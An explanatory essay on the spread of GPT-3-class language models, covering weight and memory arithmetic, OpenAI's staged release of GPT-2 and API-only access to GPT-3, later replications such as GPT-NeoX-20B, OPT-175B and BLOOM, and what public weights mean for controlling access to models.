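# GPT-3-class language models on consumer hardware, and what their spread means for controlling access to capable models

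## GPT-3, model weights and the memory they need

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to a limited group of users that June. At the launch, OpenAI (2020) offered it only through an API, an interface that sends a user's text to the developer's servers and returns the model's continuation, but never the model itself. OpenAI chose this partly so that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. In a separate announcement that September, OpenAI (2020) made an exception for Microsoft, licensing GPT-3 for use in Microsoft's own products.

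On 11 March 2023 the software developer Simon Willison ran a "GPT-3 class" model on a personal laptop, something he had expected to take a few more years (Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). The model was a version of Meta's LLaMA with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. Neither OpenAI nor Meta could switch it off once it was on the laptop.

### Tokens, weights and training

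A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Most of the computation is multiplying numbers that represent the text by fixed numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights hold what the model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and some fairly ordinary software can run the model without its developer.

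GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes its design in enough detail to show where they are. The model has 96 layers, and each token is represented inside each layer by a list of 12,288 numbers. A standard layer of this type has four square grids of weights, 12,288 on a side, which combine information from different tokens, and two grids four times that size, which process each token separately. That comes to 12 × 12,288², or about 1.8 billion weights per layer and 174 billion for all 96. Most of the remainder is a table that converts tokens into numbers.

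The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training software runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. These shifts are meant to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum and 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average more. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, plus books and Wikipedia.

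Brown and colleagues also worked out how much arithmetic this took. Each weight needs two operations per token to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction. Counting in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, the total is:

6 × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Running the trained model requires only the first two operations, or roughly 350 billion FLOP per token. Training GPT-3 therefore took about as much computation as generating 900 billion tokens with it.

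The paper reports that the team tried to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in the tests it planned to use, but a bug left some in. The team did not retrain the model because another run would have cost too much. Generating 100 pages of text with the full model used on the order of 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. Someone who later obtains the weights avoids the large expense of training and pays only to run the model.

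### What GPT-3 could do

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a trained language model to each new task by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could write a few examples into the prompt and let the model continue the pattern, without changing the weights. This is commonly called in-context learning, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides it into zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, according to the number of examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

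The examples helped more on some tasks than on others. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggest that without examples a language model has no indication that the answer must be exactly one word, and that a single example is too few to make the pattern clear. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gain was smaller, from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several.

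GPT-3 also had weaknesses. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40% on the three parts, where guessing among the three answers gives 33%. A model that matches GPT-3 would therefore write fluently and recall a great deal, but do little better than chance on some kinds of inference.

### Two meanings of "GPT-3-class"

Willison's phrase can mean either a GPT-3-sized model, which has about as many weights as GPT-3, or a GPT-3-level model, which matches GPT-3 on standard tests, whatever its size.

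A model doesn't have to be as large as GPT-3 to perform at its level. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, all on 300 billion tokens, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with size. But that result describes one training recipe. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports that LLaMA-13B outperforms the full GPT-3 on most benchmarks, though it has only 13 billion weights, the same number as OpenAI's second-largest version.

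GPT-3-sized models from other developers came earlier. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) named OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B as the largest public models of the time, although Meta gave the OPT-175B weights only to researchers whose requests it approved. OPT-175B was an attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on how such models spread between organisations, counts it as the first explicit replication completed, 23 months after GPT-3.

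The GPT-3-class model that ran on a laptop in March 2023 was a different and much smaller model than Meta's May 2022 replica of GPT-3, though it reached similar scores. Much of the confusion about "replicating GPT-3" comes from conflating the two, which can lead readers to think that engineers had shrunk the replica to fit on a laptop within ten months.

Training compute is a third yardstick. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a companion text to the case studies, sets the threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model at 10²³ FLOP, a little under a third of what GPT-3 took. It also describes this as a flawed proxy, since a developer can waste any amount of compute. Test scores seem a better guide to what a model can do, but they have to come from that same model. Meta tested LLaMA-13B at full precision, whereas Willison ran a compressed copy. Calling that copy "GPT-3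 class" was a reasonable inference from Meta's results, but nobody had yet tested the copy itself.

### How much memory the weights take

GPT-3 uses practically all of its weights for every token it produces, so a computer that runs it at a useful speed has to keep them all in fast memory. The space they need follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

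Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. For GPT-3 that gives 175 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 350 billion bytes, or 350 GB. Frantar and colleagues give 326 GB for the same weights because they define a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes rather than 1,000³. Both figures are minimums, since the text in progress and the computer's other programs also need memory. In a data centre, 350 GB takes five Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB each, and Willison put the price of each at more than $8,000.

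Home devices have far less memory, and a worldwide shortage of memory chips has recently held the amount down. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026), using figures from Apple's developer software, found that Apple's newest phones have no more memory than the previous year's Pro models. Laptop makers had begun to treat 16 GB as standard, but Freedman (2026), in *8GB of RAM is back on laptops*, found that companies including Dell, Acer and Microsoft were selling 8 GB machines again. In late November, Amir (2026) reported in *Bad news, budget fans* that Asus expects to do the same with its basic computers.

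Buyers with more money can get much more memory. Neowin's *Apple upgrades MacBook Pro with M5 Pro and M5 Max chips* gives the maximum memory Apple offers in its high-end laptops, and Bùi (2026), in *Apple introduces M6 and M5 Ultra chips*, lists a desktop Mac Studio starting at $5,499. Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists the memory of its top gaming card. Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090* puts the card's street price at two and a half times its official price.

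| Device | Memory | Weights that fit at 16 bits | Share of GPT-3's 350 GB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 | 8 GB | 4 billion | 2% | MacRumors |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | 6 billion | 3% | MacRumors |
| Budget laptop | 8 GB | 4 billion | 2% | Freedman |
| GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 16 billion | 9% | Nvidia |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, base model | 96 GB | 48 billion | 27% | Bùi |
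| MacBook Pro, M5 Max, largest option | 128 GB | 64 billion | 37% | Neowin |

The third column is generous because it assumes the model can use all of the device's memory. Phones in particular need some of it for other software. Google's two phone-sized models of 2026 take up about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB, and according to The Decoder they require phones with 6 GB and 8 GB of memory respectively, so each model uses less than a third of the phone's memory.

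The RTX 5090 is also not typical of what people own. In the July 2026 survey of users of Steam, a large online games shop, 25.9% had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.32% had 8 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026). The 16 GB figure may be too high, because HotHardware's *Steam gaming standard shifts 16GB VRAM GPUs 8 core CPUs* suggests that it includes many machines with no separate graphics card, which use part of their main memory for graphics.

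Since the memory of ordinary devices is barely growing, models have to use fewer weights or fewer bits per weight. Cutting GPT-3 from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink it to 87.5 GB, which would fit in the memory of the largest MacBook Pro but not a phone. Reducing the number of weights as well saves far more memory. LLaMA-13B at 4 bits needs 6.5 GB by the formula, though the file on Willison's laptop was just under 8 GB because the compressed format stores some additional numbers alongside the weights.

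### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

To run a model at home, a person first needs its weights. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models to itself, so everyone else uses them through Google's services. Its Gemma models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights and run them. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) describes the April 2026 Gemma models as products of the same research as Gemini 3, so a company can release the weights of some models while withholding those of closely related ones.

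"Open-source" should mean more than public weights. In ordinary software, it refers to source code that anyone may read, change and pass on. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the training data and training code, which a developer can keep private while publishing the weights. But people use the term loosely. When OpenAI explained its choice of an API in 2020, one of its three reasons was that a developer cannot adjust access to an "open source model" after releasing it, which is true of any model whose weights are public. OpenAI later quoted the same explanation in a comment to a US government agency on "open model weights".

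Models also differ in their licences. Gemma 4 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. When Meta released LLaMA in 2023, it gave researchers access on request and prohibited commercial products. Within days someone had posted an unofficial download link, and after that the terms restrained only people who chose to follow them. For controlling access, LLaMA was an open-weight model from then on, despite its licence.

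The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, refuse requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. Willison called this "a thin layer of defence" against spam, scams and disinformation, and thought it had gone once people could run such models on their own machines. OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind its API, but another company still trained a model that matched it, and strangers passed that model around. It is unclear what control over the first release achieves if capability spreads this way to hardware that nobody supervises.

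## How OpenAI limited access to GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had held back a language model before GPT-3. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 3 GB, so an ordinary gaming computer of the time could run the model. OpenAI could therefore control who used it only by keeping the weights private.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people might use GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked social media posts. The model usually took a few tries to produce a good sample, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit about half of its samples were reasonable. This unreliability would do little to prevent spam, because spammers can discard the bad samples.

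OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. The company expected other researchers to reproduce the model eventually, but thought its decision would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure whether the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

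According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its plan in May 2019 and decided to release the remaining versions of GPT-2 in steps. In this "staged release", as OpenAI called it, the company published larger and larger versions and paused between them so that people could study each one. The full sequence took nearly nine months.

| Date (2019) | Weights in the version released | Share of full model | Outside access to the full model |
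|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | None announced |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Selected partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Four research organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Everyone |

Older accounts give the two smallest versions as 117 and 345 million, a counting error that OpenAI's *GPT2-1.5b LLM* corrects.

Before the May release, OpenAI weighed how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how much demand there was for harmless uses, and whether anyone was already misusing the published version. It also considered how soon others would train and publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already build a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so publishing it would give them little new. Later writers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that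 a release adds to what people can already do.

By August, researchers at Cornell University had tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% found them credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. OpenAI said such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version. It gave the full model to teams at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas, who studied disinformation, extremist use, bias and detection.

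Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last step to 5 November. OpenAI published its conclusions with the weights:

- In Cornell's survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
- The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
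- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text.
- The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.
- Researchers still lacked agreed standards for studying bias in language models.

The small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Comparing a version with the one before it is a fair way to judge a single step, but a developer that relies only on such comparisons can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million-parameter version to the full model, more than four times the increase in the last step.

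The detector was also weaker than it sounds. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. OpenAI could base its finding about misuse only on what it observed from outside, because people who had downloaded the smaller versions were running them on their own machines. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

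### Two replications in 2019

Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, trained a model of the same size. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated having spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of personal money on the project. Google supplied the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI processors, for free through a research programme. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

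Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely options. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. Leahy thought it wrote no better than the smallest version of GPT-2. The hardware was at least as powerful as OpenAI's, and Leahy blamed differences in the training settings, some of which OpenAI had never published. By withholding the training code, OpenAI had made at least this replication harder, although Leahy believed the faults were easy to fix.

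On 13 June Leahy announced that the model would stay private. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not settled the matter, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, persuaded Leahy. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a model that really is dangerous, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's requests for delay. Leahy said that the copy's weakness had, if anything, made publishing more tempting. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which published open models patterned on GPT-3.

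In late August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice and put the weights of their copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. They and their colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They also used the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI had published with the small versions of GPT-2, so the early stages of the release helped them copy the full model. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again provided it. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

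They argued that waiting made sense only if such models were hard to reproduce, and that two beginners had just shown otherwise. This seems right for the last ten weeks of OpenAI's schedule, when anyone who wanted a model of about GPT-2's ability could already have one. OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give other developers a full test case.

It is less convincing about the preceding six months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. The team behind Grover and the AI company Hugging Face had also adopted staged releases for their own models. The delay therefore depended on the cooperation of everyone with a copy, and it ended when one team decided not to cooperate, a decision OpenAI could influence but not prevent.

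### What a GPT-2-level model costs now

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a public project for training small language models cheaply. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train (32 processors × 168 hours × $8 per processor-hour). His target is a model that beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, rather than an exact copy. In October 2025 this took about 12 hours on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, according to *nanochat* (Willison, 2025). At $24 an hour, that cost $288. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy needed 3.04 hours, or $73.

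Karpathy's *Leaderboard* records a training time of 1.80 hours on 9 March 2026, which costs about $43 at the same rate, a thousandth of the 2019 figure. An AI system found all the improvements in that last step by running its own experiments on a smaller model. Karpathy attributes the longer decline to better processors, software, training methods and data. The prices cover only a single successful run, not the experiments that led to it, but someone who copies the published recipe doesn't have to repeat those experiments.

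A developer that withheld GPT-2 today would therefore be withholding a model that a hobbyist can train in an afternoon. OpenAI's training run for GPT-3, however, took about 7,000 times as much computation as Karpathy's January run, so in 2020 the company could expect secrecy to last longer.

### GPT-3 behind an API

Besides control over misuse, OpenAI gave two reasons in June 2020 for offering GPT-3 only as a service. Selling access would help pay for its research, and a service would reach more people than a download because few organisations apart from big companies could run such a large model themselves.

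Developers had to join a waiting list for GPT-3, and OpenAI admitted them gradually. Anyone who built a product on the model needed a second approval before opening it to the public. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how freely those users could steer the model's text, how risky the application was and what the developer would do about abuse. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and for products that lacked adequate safeguards against such misuse by their users.

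In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, so developers in the countries it served could sign up and start at once. It credited progress on safety, including versions of the model that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful text. Unlike GPT-2's staged release, this one expanded the number of users without releasing the weights, so OpenAI could have reversed any step.

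Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named the general approach in *Structured Access* (2022). Earlier debates had treated a model mainly as information and focused on how much of it to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy of it. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reconstructing it. Both are easier when the model runs on the developer's servers than on the user's computer.

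An API is one of several ways to limit access to a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, orders the options from fully closed, where only the developer can use the model, through staged release, a hosted website, an API and downloadable weights, to fully open, which includes the training data and code. GPT-2 is the paper's example of staged release, and GPT-3 is its example of API access. The levels do not quite form a single scale, because staged release describes how access changes over time, while the others describe what people have at a given moment. The important boundary for control is between API access and downloadable weights.

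### Controls that end when the weights are public

While a developer holds the only copies of the weights, it can do at least four things that it cannot do afterwards.

- It can monitor use. Every request and every answer passes through its servers, so it can look for one customer producing thousands of similar product reviews, for instance. A downloaded model runs without contacting anyone.
- It can ban users. Access to an API requires an account, which the developer can close. A file on someone's computer needs no account.
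- It can update safeguards. If people find a way around a filter, the developer can fix it once on the server and the fix applies to everyone. On a home computer the filter is a separate program that the user can leave out. Training the model itself to refuse requests lasts longer, but users who have the weights can train it further, as the Middlebury team did when it taught GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.
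- It can withdraw the model altogether. After publication it can take down its own download page, but other people's copies go on working.

The loss of control is permanent because copying a file is almost free and leaves the original intact. To undo a release, the developer would have to find and delete every copy, including those on disconnected machines, since any remaining copy could be spread again. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but enforcing it means identifying the offender and going to court.

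A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, but one that begins with an API can still publish them later, much as OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights after months of study. This favours starting with an API when nobody knows how harmful a model will be, because it leaves room to correct a mistake. In the meantime, everyone with a legitimate use for the weights has to do without them.

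An API doesn't give complete control either. A banned user can return under another name, and a request for a fake review can look just like a request for advertising copy. Customers also keep the answers they receive and can use them to train other models. All four controls also depend on the weights staying secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked too.

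### Objections to holding models back

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many people on Twitter and in the press called it a publicity stunt. But OpenAI had written in its charter almost a year earlier that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less. After withholding the model, it spent months on the studies it had promised, then released it. This suggests the company's concern was sincere, though its motives may still have been mixed, because telling the public that a product is too dangerous to release advertises it whatever the intention.

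People also disagreed about how dangerous GPT-2 was. Some critics compared it to Photoshop, which had made pictures easy to fake without causing the disaster that people might have feared. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The day after the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). It set out a case for release, saying that this side had received little careful thought, but did not say that OpenAI had been wrong.

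Researchers' more practical complaint was that they needed access to a model to build detectors for its text. Gokaslan and colleagues gave this as a reason for publishing their own model. OpenAI had tried to meet the need in May by releasing about 250,000 text samples from each version of GPT-2, which outsiders could study without the weights. By November it had largely accepted this argument and said it was publishing the full model to help people detect its output.

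Giving selected partners early access only partly answers the complaint, since the developer chooses the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey led by researchers at Stanford University, warns that auditors may fear losing their access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access during a staged release. It also describes how, after Google published the weights of its language models BERT and M-BERT, other people could adapt them to languages with too little text to train a model from scratch. A board could not easily replace this benefit, because although it might admit a few such projects, it would have to know about them first.

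The objection about power applies more strongly to GPT-3. A company that controls the only copy decides which uses are acceptable and what to charge for them, and it may favour its partners, as OpenAI did when it licensed the model to Microsoft. OpenAI's argument about size was a reasonable reply for home users in 2020, because nobody could run 350 GB of weights on a laptop. It was always weak for universities and companies with their own servers, and it became weaker as models of similar ability shrank.

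Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, returned to the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark had come to think people can be right about a future risk but badly wrong about when it will arrive, which becomes a serious problem when they use the expected risk to justify a policy in the present. Clark applied this lesson to governments too, warning that they rarely give back powers once they have them. But Willison notes that Clark still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should systematically monitor how AI spreads and what it can do.

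## Retraining GPT-3 from published information

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but published a long paper about the model. The paper gave the number and width of the model's layers, the learning rate used in training, and roughly where the training text came from. It also gave scores on dozens of tests, so another team that trained a copy could check it against the original.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, left out the training code and the training text. A model this large has to be split across hundreds of processors during training, which takes engineers with experience of similar projects. A team retraining GPT-3 also needed access to those processors for long enough to perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

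Knowing the published training settings saves money, because the only way to test a setting is to train a model with it. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies, estimates that knowing all of them saves about 8% of the computing cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%.

### EleutherAI's smaller models

EleutherAI, the collective that Connor Leahy co-founded, wanted to replicate GPT-3 and began with the missing training data. In 2020 it assembled the Pile, a public dataset of about 825 GB from 22 sources, including research papers, film subtitles, computer code and emails from the energy company Enron. In 2021 it released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion. Google lent EleutherAI processors through the same kind of free programme that Leahy had used for GPT-2, but too few to train a model the size of GPT-3.

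CoreWeave, a young cloud computing company that wanted to test its hardware, then provided 96 Nvidia A100 processors for free. EleutherAI used them to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights, and released it in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team based some training settings on OpenAI's paper because experimenting at full size was impractical. They chose a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) between the ones OpenAI had listed for its models with 13 billion and 175 billion weights, and copied the amount of text OpenAI had processed per adjustment.

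EleutherAI probably stopped at 20 billion weights because it lacked the computing power for more. Each processor managed 117 trillion operations per second, so all 96 together managed about 1.12 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, GPT-3's training would have taken most of a year:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 1.12 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second ≈ 28 million seconds, or 324 days

GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on about 472 billion tokens. The formula used for GPT-3 gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 58 days of uninterrupted training.

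Anyone could download the finished model. Black and colleagues thought the cheapest way to run it was on two top-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card, so a well-equipped hobbyist could already run a 20-billion-parameter model at home in early 2022.

They defended the release partly by arguing that leading companies would learn little from it, because those companies already had better models and the most valuable knowledge, that making language models larger works at all, was public. This is a good answer to the worry that the release would speed up those companies. On misuse, they argued that the governments and companies able to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. That may be true, but it doesn't show that individuals would add little harm.

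### OPT-175B and its logbook

Meta had the processors that EleutherAI lacked. In May 2022 it announced OPT-175B, which matches GPT-3 in number of layers, width and number of weights. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say in *OPT* that they largely followed OpenAI's published settings. They built their dataset from existing public collections, including parts of the Pile and a large archive of Reddit comments, and split the text into tokens with the program OpenAI had released alongside GPT-2.

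Meta also published the logbook its engineers kept during training. The team had 992 A100 processors, each reaching up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the processors would have finished GPT-3's arithmetic in about 25 days, but breakdowns interrupted the run over two months. Hardware failures forced engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service for checks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the software restarted itself at least 70 more times, for a total of nearly two restarts a day. Each time, training resumed from the last saved copy of the weights and lost any progress made since.

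The training was also unstable. The model's average prediction error should fall steadily, but at times it shot up and did not recover. The engineers then went back to an earlier copy of the weights and continued with a lower learning rate. They also lowered the limit on how far a single step could move the weights, from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched to a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

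OpenAI's list of settings was therefore not a complete set of instructions, even for a team that followed it closely. Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually leave such improvised changes out of their papers, probably because testing each one separately would take much more computation. By publishing the logbook, Meta gave new teams some of the experience they would otherwise have had to hire people for.

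### BLOOM and GLM-130B

Two more models of about this size followed within three months. BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers started by the AI company Hugging Face. French state research agencies contributed about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. GLM-130B, which works in English and Chinese, came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI paid for the computing.

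| Model | Released | Weights | Who supplied the computing | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | 2.7 billion | Google | Anyone |
| GPT-J-6B | 2021 | 6 billion | Google | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | Meta | Researchers whom Meta approved, for non-commercial use |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | French state agencies | Anyone |
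| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | Zhipu AI | People who applied, as of October 2022 |

Meta was the only one of these groups that paid for its own processors. It published OPT models of up to 66 billion weights for anyone to download, and restricted access only to the largest model.

### Why models of GPT-3's size fell short of it

Zhang and colleagues evaluated OPT-175B on 16 of the tests OpenAI had used, with OpenAI's prompts. Without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. Its scores on the other three were erratic, partly because those tests are short. The shortest has 56 questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost two percentage points.

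Cottier found that OPT-175B scored about two percentage points worse than GPT-3 on average across the 14 tests that allowed a comparison. The cutoff for a successful replication, which Cottier describes as somewhat arbitrary, was also two points. Under a slightly stricter cutoff, nobody had replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. In January 2023, Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

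Differences in training text probably explain part of the gap. OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements but more likely to produce toxic text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that unmoderated Reddit comments in its training text account for both. BLOOM was trained on many languages, so presumably less of its training was in English, the language of most of these tests. EleutherAI's models were trained on the Pile, which contains a lot of mathematics, and they did better at arithmetic than GPT-3 models of similar size. But GPT-NeoX-20B scored clearly lower than a smaller Meta model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and Black and colleagues could not explain why.

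Borrowed training settings may also have reduced quality. Black and colleagues write that theirs were almost certainly not the best for a model trained on different text and with a slightly different design. Meta's repeated restarts at lower learning rates may have made its model somewhat worse too. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed, since finding out would mean training several more models of this size.

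Some of the gap may come from differences in how the models were tested. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce OpenAI's score on MultiRC, a reading test, by querying GPT-3 through the API, so OpenAI had probably run the test differently.

The difference was larger for ordinary users than these scores indicate. Given a direct instruction, OPT-175B tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also easily got stuck repeating itself. Meta had copied the 2020 version of GPT-3, but by 2022 OpenAI's customers were using versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

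GLM-130B may be the exception. It has a quarter fewer weights than GPT-3 but reportedly scored four points higher on LAMBADA and one point higher on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. Cottier suspects that its developers chose favourable results to highlight, but still thinks the model was probably better than GPT-3.

### What took 23 months

Cottier's study covers nine models, including GPT-3, and draws on about 500 hours of research and on interviews or emails with some 30 experts. Its cost figures are estimates from public information. Cottier considers each range in brackets 90% likely to contain the true value.

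| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better processors account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which rents for a similar price but has 2.5 times the peak speed and, in the version Meta used, 2.5 times the memory. The later models also took less energy to train. *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience's paper on its model, lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, 324 for OPT-175B and 433 for BLOOM.

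Cottier concludes that access to computing power was the main obstacle for would-be developers, followed by expertise. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries (plausible range 3 to 81), and raw training text cost even less than salaries. But salaries understate how scarce experienced people were. Cottier estimates that with about $10 million for computing, a team could have managed with four people who had two years' experience between them. With $2 million, it would have had little room for mistakes, and only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to succeed.

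This explains why EleutherAI did not replicate GPT-3, but it explains the whole 23 months less convincingly. Meta could have afforded the project much earlier. It took 78 days to produce a trained model and about four more months to publish it, so it must have started roughly 16 months after OpenAI's paper appeared. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper, but announced it a year later and did not release the weights. Cottier thinks that before GPT-3, DeepMind and Google already had the money and the engineers, and lacked only the insight that such large models would be so useful. The 23 months therefore seem to measure how long it took a wealthy organisation to decide both to build a GPT-3-sized model and to share its weights.

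Published tools and data made the work easier in the meantime. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which developers publish datasets, software and smaller models that each help others reproduce a model that remains secret. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for spreading a model's training over many processors, and the teams behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all used it. EleutherAI made the Pile dataset for its own models, and Meta then used part of it. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner, but Meta only about two weeks.

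Cottier ranks publicity as having sped things up even more. Excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply when people with API access began posting its output on Twitter. API access protected the weights, but it also let thousands of people show why a competitor might want a similar model.

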